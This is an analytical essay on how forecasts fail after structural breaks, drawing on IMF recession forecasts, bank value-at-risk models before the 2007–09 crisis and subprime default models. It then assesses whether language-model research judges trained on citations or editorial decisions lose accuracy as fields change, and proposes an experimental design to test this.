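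Three findings count against a simple bias towards good news:

- IMF staff do not have to please the same customers as bank economists, but they miss the same recessions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups may copy each other or both rely on government forecasts.
- Forecasters miss booms as well. An and colleagues looked at years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average, and even in December of those years the forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low.
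- In late 2022, most economists in several widely reported surveys expected a US recession within a year. The economy instead grew by more than 2% in 2023.

The 2023 false alarm is compatible with a fear of standing alone, because many forecasters predicted that recession. Incentives can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Owen Lamont, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Euromoney that forecasters who depend on publicity make bolder predictions. The evidence shows that forecasters cluster, but not how much of the delay this causes.

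The best test of forecasters' tendency to predict a return to trend comes after a recession has begun, when they already know they are in one. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, An and Loungani (2020) examined the IMF's forecasts for the year after the start of each of 436 recessions between 1990 and 2019. Output recovered that year in 291 cases and fell again in the other 145. In April of the first recession year, the IMF forecast a recovery about equally often in both groups, in 269 of the 291 recoveries (92%) and 132 of the 145 further declines (91%).

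Predicting a recovery is sensible because two recessions in three end within a year, as Loungani and Trehan argued. But a forecaster who allowed for the other third would lower the growth forecast enough for the errors to average out to zero. The IMF's forecasts were too high by 1.9 points on average over all 436 cases, and by 8.4 points in the 132 cases where it wrongly predicted a recovery. These forecasts improved slowly, and in October of the second year the IMF was predicting growth for that year in 61 of the 145 cases where the recession was still going on.

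Individual recessions show the same pattern. Britain was in recession in 1991 and 1992, but throughout 1991 and until mid-1992 forecasters expected 1992 to be a normal year. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that an equilibrium-correction model makes the same kind of error even if it was exactly right before the break.

The IMF's forecasts also involve judgement, so these results cannot separate a model's pull towards trend from its users' belief that the economy will return to normal, since both produce the same forecast. Recessions are rare and information about them arrives late, which is enough to explain why forecasters give no warning a year ahead. The slow revision afterwards needs another explanation, and the evidence is strongest for the pull towards trend.

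In 2010, predictions of a robust recovery led many advanced economies to begin cutting spending or raising taxes. An and Loungani write that many observers thought the shift premature, and that it may have contributed to the weak recovery that followed.

### Right in nine years out of ten

Suppose a country has four recessions in 40 years. A forecaster who never predicts a recession is right in 36 of those years, or 90%. A colleague predicts eight recessions, of which three happen. The colleague misses one, gives five false alarms and is right in 34 years, or 85%.

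Suppose that a company pays £1 million to prepare for a recession and loses £10 million if one arrives when it is unprepared. If it relies on the forecaster with the 90% record, it loses £40 million over the 40 years. If it relies on the colleague, it spends £8 million on preparations and loses £10 million in the recession that the colleague missed, for a total of £18 million. With these costs, the company should prepare whenever the chance of a recession is above 10%, and three in eight of the colleague's warnings were correct.

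By this measure, even a habitual pessimist can be worth listening to. Lamont complained that Shilling had predicted the last three recessions and 15 others that never happened. Preparing for all 18 would have cost this company £18 million, compared with £30 million for ignoring him.

The real figures are close to the example. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153 of An and colleagues' 1,306 cases, while the average forecast made in April of the previous year was right in 1,150.

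A better score is the share of recessions that forecasters predicted minus the share of other years in which they gave a false alarm. Someone who never predicts a recession scores zero, as does someone who predicts one every year. The April forecasts score about 3 points out of 100 (3.3% minus 0.7%), and the forecasts from October of the recession year score 74.

A learned research judge could have the same kind of record. If it picks the more cited paper 80% of the time for nine years and 50% of the time in the year after a break, it averages 77% over the decade. To see the problem, an evaluator would have to score the years just after breaks separately, and a single research field might have only one or two of them. Loungani dealt with a similar shortage by pooling countries, and an evaluator could pool fields whose breaks came at different times.

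## Risk models fitted to calm years

In recessions, economists' forecasts were wrong about the average. A forecast's margin of error can also be wrong, as it becomes too narrow if the series starts to vary more than it did in the past. Banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with margins estimated from quiet years.

### The Great Moderation

The US economy became much steadier from about 1984, a change economists call the Great Moderation. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, Stock and Watson (2003) report that the standard deviation of four-quarter output growth was 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. Average growth hardly changed over the same periods, at 3.2%, 2.9% and 3.0%.

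Two pairs of economists independently dated the break to the first quarter of 1984. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, used a model that switches between booms and recessions and found that the difference in growth between them had also narrowed. McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, tested each quarter in the middle 70% of their data as a possible break date and chose the one with the strongest evidence of a change in the noise. The variance of growth was more than four times as large before the break as after it. They found no break in the mean or in persistence, so a forecaster who monitored only average errors would have missed the change.

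Economists recognised the change slowly. According to Stock and Watson, two Federal Reserve economists described it in an internal memo in 1990. McConnell and Perez Quiros issued a first version of their paper in 1997, 13 years after the break, and the first journal articles followed in 1999 and 2000. Even then, Stock and Watson could only place the break between late 1982 and the third quarter of 1985, with 67% confidence.

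A model with an outdated variance can miss a recession. McConnell and Perez Quiros fitted a standard model that sorts quarters into expansions and recessions and assumes the same amount of noise throughout. It almost entirely missed the recession of 1990–91, while a version with two levels of noise detected it easily, because a fall in output is stronger evidence of recession when there is less noise. By their estimates, growth in the calm period averaged 0.76% a quarter in expansions and −0.54% in recessions. With those averages, a 0.5% fall in quarterly output is about 2.5 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion if the noise variance is the old 0.87, and nearly 300 times as likely if it is the new 0.14.

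The opposite mistake is to treat a calm period as permanent. Stock and Watson, with many caveats, credited better policy with 10–25% of the moderation and attributed most of the rest to smaller shocks, or good luck. The New York Fed based its margin of error for 2008 on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, all within the calm period. If errors are normally distributed, that margin implies a miss as large as the one in 2008 about once in 400,000 forecasts. If the errors had been twice as large, in line with the greater variation in output before 1984, such a miss would happen about once in 50.

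The 2008 recession does not seem to have ended the moderation, because *Great Moderation and Great Recession* reports that the volatility of US output stayed low afterwards. The calm regime could therefore include a very large fall in output, although its first two decades contained nothing similar.

### Value at risk

Banks summarise the risk of their trading positions with a figure called value at risk. It is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. UBS, a Swiss bank, calculated it in three steps:

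1. Choose a window of past data. UBS used five years, or about 1,250 trading days.
2. Estimate the distribution of gains and losses. UBS applied the price changes from each past day to its current positions, which gave about 1,250 hypothetical results.
3. Find the loss threshold. At 99% confidence, this is the loss that only 1% of the results exceed, roughly the thirteenth worst of the 1,250.

An exception is a day on which the bank loses more than the threshold. At 99% confidence, a bank should have two or three a year.

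Suppose a bank owns £100 million of shares whose daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7%. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) gives this as the typical volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2004 to 2006. On the worst 1% of days, returns are more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the bank loses more than £1.63 million.

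Now volatility doubles to 1.4%. The threshold of £1.63 million is only 1.16 standard deviations below the average, and losses exceed it on 12% of days. The bank has about 31 exceptions a year instead of two or three, although its average return is still zero.

The window slowly absorbs the new volatility. The table shows the chance of an exception on a given day in this example under three ways of estimating the standard deviation. The last method gives the most recent day a weight of 6% and each earlier day 94% of the weight of the day after it.

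| Time since volatility doubled | Five-year window | One-year window | Recent days weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| One month | 11.7% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Three months | 10.6% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| One year | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Jorion made a similar comparison with actual share prices. From mid-2007, the one-year window, which he calls typical of banks' models, consistently gave lower volatility estimates than the method that gives more weight to recent days. That method depends mainly on the last few weeks of data, so its estimates also fluctuate more when the true volatility has not changed.

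### Exceptions in 2007

UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007, when two or three were expected. Jorion considers the difference large enough to prove that the bank's risk system was flawed. The 2007 exceptions were the bank's first since 1998. It should have had about 20 from 1999 to 2006, and with a correct threshold the chance of having none is about two in a billion. The threshold was therefore wrong in the calm years too, but in a direction that caused no losses. Banks often included fees and commissions in the daily results they compared with the threshold, which may have hidden some trading losses.

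Other banks had very different results. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* gives the figures for the third quarter of 2007. The expected numbers assume 63 trading days.

| Bank | Confidence level | Expected exceptions | Actual exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 5 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 |
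| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 |

Lehman Brothers had exactly the expected number of exceptions a year before it went bankrupt. A correct count of exceptions means the threshold was about right for daily trading losses. It does not measure how large the worst losses could be or predict whether other banks will keep lending.

Despite the turmoil in 2007, the average one-day value at risk that UBS reported fell slightly, from 173 million Swiss francs in 2006 to 165 million in 2007.

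UBS attributed its exceptions to conditions from the end of July onwards. If all 29 fell in the last five months of the year, the bank had an exception on more than a quarter of trading days in that period. In the share example, volatility would have to rise nearly fourfold to produce that many. But UBS's mortgage securities were also losing value for months, so its average daily result had probably fallen. With unchanged volatility, an average daily loss of about 1.7 standard deviations would produce the same number of exceptions, so the count alone cannot distinguish a shift in the mean from a shift in the variance.

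### A window without a crisis

Most of the losses at UBS came from securities backed by US mortgages. A bank creates these by pooling thousands of loans and selling ranked claims on the repayments. Holders of the senior claims are paid first, so rating agencies gave many of these claims their highest grade, AAA.

These ratings relied on a period of rising house prices. A homeowner in difficulty can usually sell or refinance while prices are rising, so few borrowers default. UBS's method could not compensate for this, because replaying past days cannot produce a loss worse than the worst day in the window. Jorion adds that UBS modeled its AAA mortgage claims using the yields of ordinary AAA company bonds. Even a window that included a housing crash would therefore have measured their risk poorly.

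*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites an index based on the cost of insuring AAA claims on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. The index fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. The fall overstates the defaults investors expected, since it also reflects fear and a shortage of buyers. But default models were wrong too. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without proof of income by about 60%.

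Rajan and his co-authors tested whether such models could fail without a housing crash. They fitted a default model to subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, using facts that a lender can document, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The model predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards, including those made from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were rising. Its predictions became worse over time.

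Their explanation is that lenders changed how they chose borrowers. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to check what the documents leave out, such as whether the borrower is about to lose a job. A lender that sells the loan cannot prove such things to the buyer, so it has little reason to find them out. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. A careful lender rejects 15 of the 20, so 5 of its 85 loans (6%) default. A model fitted to those loans predicts a 6% default rate for that score. If lenders then stop checking and accept everyone, 20% default, even though the applicants and their scores are the same as before.

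The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The predictions were worst for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom undocumented information is most useful. They were better for loans with full documentation. As a check, Rajan and his co-authors fitted a model to loans without full documentation from the first part of the early period and predicted defaults on such loans made in 1999 and 2000. The errors averaged about zero.

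House prices still explain part of the failure. When the researchers refitted the model over a moving window and included the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained. This test favored the model, because no forecaster would have known those later prices. The remaining error is evidence that the relationship between a borrower's record and the risk of default had changed.

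In the 2015 version, Rajan and his co-authors emphasise that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts, even when unreported facts were bad. Similarly, if a research judge reads only titles and abstracts and its scores are used to decide funding, researchers could have an incentive to write abstracts that score well. A given kind of abstract may then stop being a sign of good work.

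### Correlations that changed together

A mortgage pool is safer than a single mortgage only if borrowers default for separate reasons. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and its senior claim loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss on the senior claim is about 0.08%.

Now suppose that house prices fall in one year out of ten. Each loan has a 46% chance of default in that year and a 6% chance in each of the other nine. The overall chance of default is still 10% per loan, but the senior claim now loses money about 10% of the time, more than 100 times as often. An analyst with data only from the nine good years would see loans default independently at a rate of 6%, and would put the chance of a loss on the senior claim below one in a million.

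Jorion identifies fitting models to calm years as the flaw in the AAA ratings. Agencies estimated the correlation between defaults using data from a housing boom, so their estimate was too low.

Banks relied on the same kind of assumption across their trading business. At the end of 2006, UBS calculated ten-day values at risk for its investment bank's positions in shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities. The four values added up to 721 million francs. UBS subtracted 248 million because the four kinds of position were unlikely to have their worst losses at once, which left 473 million.

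Hedges depend on the opposite assumption, because they work only if two prices keep moving together. Jorion gives the example of a trader who buys a company bond and insurance against that company's default. Most banks' models treated the two as a single risk, so the position appeared almost safe. In 2008, as losses that banks had expected to be separate occurred together, the gap between the two prices widened sharply and caused large losses on supposedly matched positions.

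### Confidence and larger positions

A bank limits its traders' value at risk, so a calmer market allows them to take larger positions. In the share example, a limit of £1.63 million allows a position of £100 million when volatility is 0.7%, but only £50 million when it is 1.4%. If volatility falls from 1.4% to 0.7% and later returns to 1.4%, the bank holds twice the position its limit now allows, and its losses are twice what they would be at the limit. The extra loss would not occur if the bank published the estimate without using it to set positions.

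Jorion says that low volatility from 2004 to 2006 led many financial institutions to enter 2007 with a lot of borrowed money. Units across UBS bought mortgage claims partly because they paid more interest than the bank's cost of borrowing and appeared to have no risk. UBS later acknowledged that its positions were too large for the market once buyers disappeared. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's own review blamed overconfidence, inattention and poor procedures for its subprime losses. UBS wrote off $18.7 billion on these investments in 2007, more than 20 times its highest ten-day value at risk that year. The managers who set the limits and approved the positions deserve some of the blame.

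The American insurer AIG used a similar calculation to justify its expansion into financial products. Until 2007 it claimed to have $15 billion more capital than it needed, but it eventually required a $170 billion government rescue.

Large losses do not prove that a risk model was wrong. Jorion points out that American shares lost 38% in 2008, but had lost 43% in 1931. A fund with half the market's exposure should have expected to lose about 19% in such a year, and its managers may have knowingly accepted that risk. The case against UBS's model is stronger because its daily losses exceeded the threshold ten times as often as they should have.

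A research judge with an outdated estimate of its error variance could lead a laboratory into the same mistake. Suppose it forecasts that project A will return 0.6 more than project B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for errors in that difference. If the forecast is right on average, A turns out worse only about once in 44 choices. If the standard deviation has risen to 0.6, A turns out worse about once in six. A is still the better choice, but a laboratory that put its whole budget into A because the choice looked nearly certain should have kept some for B. The later section "Do learned research judges lose accuracy as a field changes?" examines how far to trust such judges' stated confidence.

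### Stressed windows and expected shortfall

Bank supervisors have tried to correct both the choice of window and the measure itself. In 2009 the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors, required banks to calculate a second value at risk from a year of severe market stress and to hold capital against both figures. In the share example, a stressed year with volatility of 1.4% gives a threshold of £3.26 million, which losses would exceed no more often than expected if volatility returned to that level. But if volatility rose to 2.8%, losses would exceed the threshold on 12% of days.

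The committee's later rules replace value at risk with expected shortfall when setting capital. Expected shortfall, which Jorion calls conditional value at risk, is the average loss on the worst days, while value at risk is only the loss at which those days begin.

Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash, gaining £0.1 million on 995 days out of 1,000 and losing £50 million on the other five. The 99% value at risk is zero, because losses occur on fewer than 1% of days. Expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days is about £10 million. But the five bad days are likely to come together in a crisis, and if the data window contains no crisis, the estimated expected shortfall is zero as well. The estimate also depends on very few observations, since the worst 2.5% of a year's trading is about six days.

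Both measures assume that the bank has a record of a relevant bad period. UBS ran stress tests in 2007, but its losses also exceeded the estimates from the tests based on past market movements. A rule requiring banks to use the worst year on record would have changed little for subprime mortgage securities in 2006, because the record covered only years in which house prices had risen.

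## Do learned research judges lose accuracy as a field changes?

Economists and banks can check decades of forecasts against outcomes. Learned research judges are only a few years old, so the evidence on whether they lose accuracy comes from a handful of experiments that trained a judge on older research and tested it on newer research. The measured losses range from nothing to about twelve percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences between the experiments, and none of them centres on a known structural break.

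### Trained to 2024, tested on 2025

Tong and colleagues trained eight judges on pairs of papers from 2024 and earlier. Each judge started from a different base model, a general language model not yet trained to predict citations. They then tested every judge on 1,000 pairs from the same years as the training pairs, with no paper in common, and on 904 pairs of papers from 2025.

In both tests, the judge reads each pair of papers twice, with the order swapped, and scores a point only if it picks the more cited paper both times. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The table's last column shows how much the base model's score changed between the two tests without citation training.

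| Base model | Earlier papers (%) | 2025 papers (%) | Change (points) | Change without training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7 | 83.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 80.9 | +3.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5 | 73.9 | −7.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9 | 72.5 | −7.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 68.8 | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.8 | 65.9 | −6.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.9 | 66.3 | +4.4 | +18.0 |
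| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 58.7 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Four judges lost about seven or eight points and the other four lost nothing. With this many pairs, a fall that large would very rarely happen by chance, so the difference between the two groups needs an explanation.

All four judges that lost accuracy are built on Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024. The Qwen3 models came out in mid-2025, so their training data could include some of the 2025 test papers. To check this, Tong and colleagues scored the Qwen3 judges separately on papers from September to December 2025, which are newer than both models. The larger judge got 81.4% right, compared with 83.4% for January to July, and the smaller one got 80.4%, compared with 80.9%. Direct exposure to the papers therefore does not explain the Qwen3 scores. But the later period has only 194 pairs, too few to rule out a fall of up to about eight points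 for the larger judge.

A newer base model has also learned from more recent writing about a field, which could help it judge papers it has never seen. The results by field fit this idea, since the four Qwen2.5 judges that declined lost between 7 and 12 points in computer science, which changes quickly, and only 2 or 3 points in physics. If the idea is right, a laboratory could keep a judge up to date partly by rebuilding it on a newer base model, which would be much faster than waiting for new papers to collect citations. The experiment cannot confirm the idea, because the two Qwen families differ in more than their dates, and physics supplied 83% of the training pairs. Llama-3.1 is also slightly older than Qwen2.5, yet its judge lost no accuracy, though it was not very accurate to begin with.

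The scores on earlier papers may also be too high. Those papers had often been online for years when developers collected text for the base models, so a base model could have learned which ones became famous. Qwen2.5-32B, with no training on citations, scored 4.2 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the earlier ones. More than half of the judge's 7.6-point fall may therefore be unrelated to what it learned from citations.

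The two tests also differ in difficulty. For the earlier papers, Tong and colleagues kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. They kept the same rule for 2025 papers in computer science and physics, but accepted a gap of 12 in mathematics and the remaining fields. The 2025 papers had only 7 to 19 months to gather citations, while many of the earlier ones had years. Without any training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model went from 5.3% to 23.3% between the two tests, which shows roughly how much a change of test can affect a score.

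Tests on unfamiliar subjects give a rough idea of how much accuracy judges might lose after a larger change. Tong and colleagues trained a second set of judges on computer science papers alone. The Qwen3-30B version scored 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on all fields and 64.4% for the untrained model. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, a subject not in the training data, the judge trained on all fields scored 70.6% and the untrained model 65.0%. On unfamiliar subjects, the judges lost much of their advantage over the untrained model, but not all of it. A structural break could be worse than an unfamiliar subject, because it could reverse a preference that the judge had learned.

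### A judge trained on older decisions

A cleaner way to measure ageing is to give the same test to two judges, one trained on older outcomes and the other on newer ones. Gong and colleagues did this for management research by training one copy of Qwen3-30B on editorial decisions from 2015 to 2020 and another on recent decisions. Both copies then sorted 120 research ideas, taken from articles published after June 2025, into four journal tiers. Each tier had 30 ideas, so guessing would get 25% right.

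The recent judge got 70 right (58.3%) and the older one got 56 (46.7%). The older judge's advantage over guessing was about two-thirds as large as the recent judge's. It also did better than journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 ideas that had a clear winner.

A difference of 14 ideas is fairly weak evidence of ageing. If the two judges were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The older judge also had fewer training examples, 3,368 compared with 4,479. But the result was similar when Gong and colleagues averaged the probabilities of two judges, which together scored 47.5% with older training data and 60.8% with recent data.

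When the older judge erred, it usually rated ideas too highly, and it rated about 50% too many as exceptional, the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. Journals received more submissions and accepted a smaller share, so work that would once have reached a top journal now appears a tier lower. In their view, the judge could still recognize good ideas, but its standards were out of date.

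Such a change works like a location shift, and it could lower a judge's accuracy without making the judge worse at ranking. Suppose a judge puts all 120 ideas in the right order but draws the line for the top tier 15 places too low, labeling 45 ideas exceptional instead of 30. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%, but it would still put the better idea first in any pair from different tiers.

The older judge's lower threshold for the top label probably doesn't explain its whole loss of accuracy. Suppose the recent judge gave the top label to about 30 ideas, and the older judge also gave it to 15 that the recent judge put in the second tier. At its usual accuracy, the recent judge would have labeled about nine of those 15 correctly. The lower threshold could therefore account for at most about nine lost correct answers, but the older judge had 14 fewer than the recent one. Either the boundaries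 between the lower tiers also moved, or the older judge had lost some of its ability to rank ideas.

A test on pairs of ideas would separate these explanations, because the judge would not have to assign tiers. Gong and colleagues ran one on a judge trained on recent decisions, which picked the idea from the higher tier in 253 of 300 pairs (84.3%). If the older judge did nearly as well, the main problem would be that the bar for each tier had moved.

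A shift in the judge's threshold for "exceptional" does no harm to a laboratory that picks the best of five ideas. But a laboratory that funds every idea the judge calls exceptional will fund 50% more ideas than it should, and the extra ones will be the weakest of the group.

### How far to trust stated confidence

Gong and colleagues trained judges that give a probability for each of four tiers, and the highest probability is the judge's confidence in its answer. In all eight fields, average confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The gap was 0.24 in psychology but only 0.07 in management. For the best-calibrated type of judge, confidence differed from accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. Of the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, 95% were right.

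These figures describe judges trained on field-specific decisions and tested under standards close to the ones they learned. If the older management judge labelled 45 ideas exceptional and only 30 were, at most two-thirds of those labels could be right, so high confidence in them would have been poorly calibrated. An average confidence of 80%, for example, would be at least 13 points too high.

As with the banks' risk models, the calculation itself would not reveal the problem. A judge computes its confidence from what it learned before the field changed, so the change does not lower that confidence unless the new ideas also look unusual to the judge.

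### Retraining at every date

A laboratory would normally retrain its judge as new outcomes arrive. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) tested this approach on nearly three million arXiv papers. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers and the publication date to predict the paper's citations after each of the first five years.

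Li and Jacobson trained a separate network for each test year, using only outcomes observable at the time. For the 2021 test, a paper from January 2018 contributed its first three years of citations, and only papers from early 2016 or before contributed all five. Because of this outcome lag, the network could learn five-year forecasts directly only from papers at least five years old, though newer papers helped indirectly through their early citations.

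Accuracy here is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the papers matches the true order and 0 if the two are unrelated. For papers from early 2021, the correlation between predicted and actual five-year citations was 0.62. Accuracy was broadly stable for test years up to 2019, then declined from 2020 to 2023 at every forecast length, despite annual retraining.

The cause of the decline is unclear. Li and Jacobson attribute it to a growing mismatch between training and test papers, driven by the rapid growth of computer science on arXiv. But accuracy within computer science stayed remarkably stable, and the decline came from physics and mathematics, which made up a shrinking share of submissions. The network may have increasingly fitted computer science at the expense of the other two fields, or citation habits in physics and mathematics may have changed, perhaps during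 the pandemic. Training a separate network for each field would help distinguish these explanations.

The stable result for computer science is interesting because the test included papers from early 2023, and many researchers changed what they worked on after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the release changed which computer science papers attract citations, the effect was too small or too local to show up across the whole subject.

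Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, retrained much more often and on narrower subjects. They used 3,200 arXiv papers on time series forecasting, sparse attention (a way to reduce the computation language models need) and image generation. They measured a paper's impact by combining citations, influential citations, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and online attention. The model learns a path for each topic over time and scores a new paper by how closely it aligns with the direction its topic is moving.

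Ding and colleagues repeated the test for 18 monthly cutoffs from June 2024 to November 2025, each time predicting the ranking of papers from the following two months. FAME's correlations averaged 0.54, 0.51 and 0.53 in three successive half-years, with no sign of a steady decline. General language models mostly scored below 0.25. The 4-billion-parameter judge that Tong and colleagues trained was steadier than those models, but well short of FAME.

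The last two cutoffs were the worst, at 0.40 and 0.37. The other 16 averaged 0.54, and none was below 0.43. The drop could be the start of a break, but the newest papers had also had the least time to gather stars and citations, so their true ranking was the least certain. Several of the methods that Ding and colleagues compared with their own also did worse at those two cutoffs, which favours uncertain rankings as the explanation. The two test periods also overlap by a month, so the two low scores are not independent.

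### Outcomes from after the forecast origin

A test over time is fair only if the judge could have been built before the test papers appeared. Otherwise, its training data can include information from the new regime and hide the accuracy the judge would have lost after a break.

Tong and colleagues seem to have counted the citations of their training papers in December 2025, which would put the judge's forecast origin near the end of the test year. If a new line of research took off in spring 2025, its papers would have cited the 2024 papers that started it, and the December count would have rewarded the judge for picking those. The judge would then do well on 2025 papers partly because its training data already reflected what happened in 2025.

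The problem is larger in the FAME experiment. Ding and colleagues measured each paper's payoff once, at the end of the study, and used that figure at all 18 cutoffs. The model for June 2024 therefore learned from stars and citations that papers received long after that month. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from real-time forecasting and suggest that future work use only the outcomes observed by each cutoff.

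A third design draws its training and test pairs from the same period. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 215,928 pairs covering 19 fields and seven kinds of impact, including patents, awards and downloads. Its citation pairs match papers from the same year between 2001 and 2020, with citations counted up to mid-2025. A judge can therefore learn from 2018 papers and be tested on papers from 2005. If it did equally well on early and late pairs, this would show that one model can fit both periods, but not that a judge trained on the early pairs could have predicted the late ones. Papers from 2001 also had 24 years to gather citations and those from 2020 only about five, so any comparison between years mixes the age of the papers with changes in the field.

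| Study | Newest training outcomes | Test papers | Other later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | About December 2025 | 2025 | Qwen3 base models date from mid-2025 |
| Gong and colleagues, older judge | Decisions up to 2020 | After June 2025 | Base model from mid-2025, and journals ranked as experts see them now |
| Li and Jacobson | 9 April of the test year | 1 January to 9 April of the test year | Text model newer than many of the test years |
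| Ding and colleagues | End of the study | Two months after each cutoff | None needed, since the outcomes already include it |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 2001–2020, the same years as the training papers | Same as above |

Li and Jacobson treat outcomes most strictly, with an overlap of only 14 weeks between the last training outcome and the first test papers. Gong and colleagues leave the longest gap, but their two judges share a base model trained on text up to about 2025, so the older judge was a recent model trained on old outcomes. A judge built entirely in 2020 might have lost more accuracy by 2025.

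### What matched pairs hide

Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, and Zhu and colleagues do so more loosely. Therefore, if citations fall equally across a subfield, the judge's accuracy doesn't change, even though every project in the subfield now has a lower payoff.

A shift of this kind matters when a laboratory chooses between subfields. Suppose papers in subfield X used to average 40 citations and papers in subfield Y 30, and X's average then falls to 20. The laboratory should move some of its work to Y. A judge trained and tested only on pairs of papers from the same subfield could keep a perfect score without learning that Y now averages more citations than X.

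Rank correlations have a similar weakness. If every paper's citations halve, the order stays the same, and so does the correlation. The MIRAI network predicts an amount rather than a winner, so Li and Jacobson could also calculate its average error for each test year. A location shift common to all papers would appear first in that error. Of the experiments here, only the journal-tier test by Gong and colleagues scores an absolute judgement over time, and it found a change in level.

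Matched pairs can reveal a break in which one kind of work gains on another within a subfield, but the rules for choosing pairs can remove the evidence. In computer science and physics, the two papers in a 2025 pair must differ by at least 32 citations, and the lower count can be at most half the higher one. Suppose type A papers averaged 80 citations and type B papers averaged 40, and a judge learned to prefer A. The table shows what happens to a typical pair as A declines.

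| Average for A | Average for B | Is the pair in the test? | Judge that still prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | Yes | Right |
| 40 | 40 | No, because the counts are equal | Wrong about half the time |
| 20 | 40 | No, because the gap is only 20 | Usually wrong |
| 8 | 40 | Yes | Wrong |

Individual papers vary around these averages, so some pairs in the middle rows would still qualify. But the rule removes many of the cases in which an old advantage has recently disappeared, and those cases would show the judge going out of date.

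A break that affects only a small part of a field also has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a tenth of all pairs compare type A with type B, and the judge's accuracy after the break drops from 80% to 20% on those pairs but stays at 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy falls to 74%, a smaller loss than the Qwen2.5 judges showed for reasons that may have had nothing to do with a break. But a laboratory that uses the judge only to choose between A and B would get bad advice four times out of five.

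To check that their judges weren't just recognising popular topics, Tong and colleagues built a set of 245 pairs in which the two abstracts are also very similar. The judges still beat their base models on these pairs. But two papers on nearly the same topic gain or lose together when interest in the topic changes, so this set is even less likely to reveal a break between topics.

None of these studies identifies a break in its test period. Stable accuracy could mean that judges handle breaks well, that no break occurred, or that a break occurred but did not show up in the pairs.

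### A before-and-after test

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to choose a break first and build the experiment around it. The best starting point is the design that Gong and colleagues used, in which an older and a newer judge take the same test:

1. Choose a field and a break date using evidence other than the judge's own errors. Language research after the release of ChatGPT is one candidate.
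2. Train one judge using only papers and outcomes from before that date, and a second judge using outcomes from after it. The base model for the first judge should also predate the break.
3. Test both judges on the same set of later papers, including pairs with small gaps, and report accuracy separately for each combination of research types.
4. Repeat all of this with the same dates in a field that had no break.

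The fourth step is necessary because judges may lose some accuracy with age even when the field doesn't change suddenly. The table gives invented results for such an experiment.

| Field | Judge trained before the date | Judge trained after it | Loss from age |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a break | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Without a break | 76% | 79% | 3 points |

Ordinary ageing would account for 3 points and the break for the other 7. With about 900 test pairs in each field, the margin of error on the 7-point estimate would be roughly plus or minus 6 points if the four scores were independent. With 200 pairs it would be about 12 points, too wide to tell a serious break from none. The design could also mislead if the comparison field was changing in ways nobody had noticed, so researchers should use several comparison fields.

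Researchers could find out whether a loss came suddenly or gradually by training ten judges, each on outcomes up to a different year, and giving them all the same test. If a break caused the loss, accuracy would be low for every judge whose training data ended before it and would jump for those whose data ended after. If the field drifted, accuracy would rise steadily with the end date of the training data. Gong and colleagues compared only two training periods, so their result fits either pattern.

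A MIRAI network trains in about five minutes on one graphics processor, so training dozens of judges would take a few hours once the text is converted to numbers. The harder requirement is a base model with no knowledge of the period after the break. Models from before ChatGPT exist, but they are weaker, and a judge built on one might score badly for that reason alone. Building both judges on the same older model would control for this, although the second judge would then be weaker than one a laboratory would use.

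None of the five studies ran this test. Li and Jacobson come closest, because they restricted the training outcomes by date and repeated their evaluation over many years. They would also need to hold the test papers fixed while varying the training date, and to compare a subject that had a dated break with one that had none.

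## Monitoring a forecaster's own record

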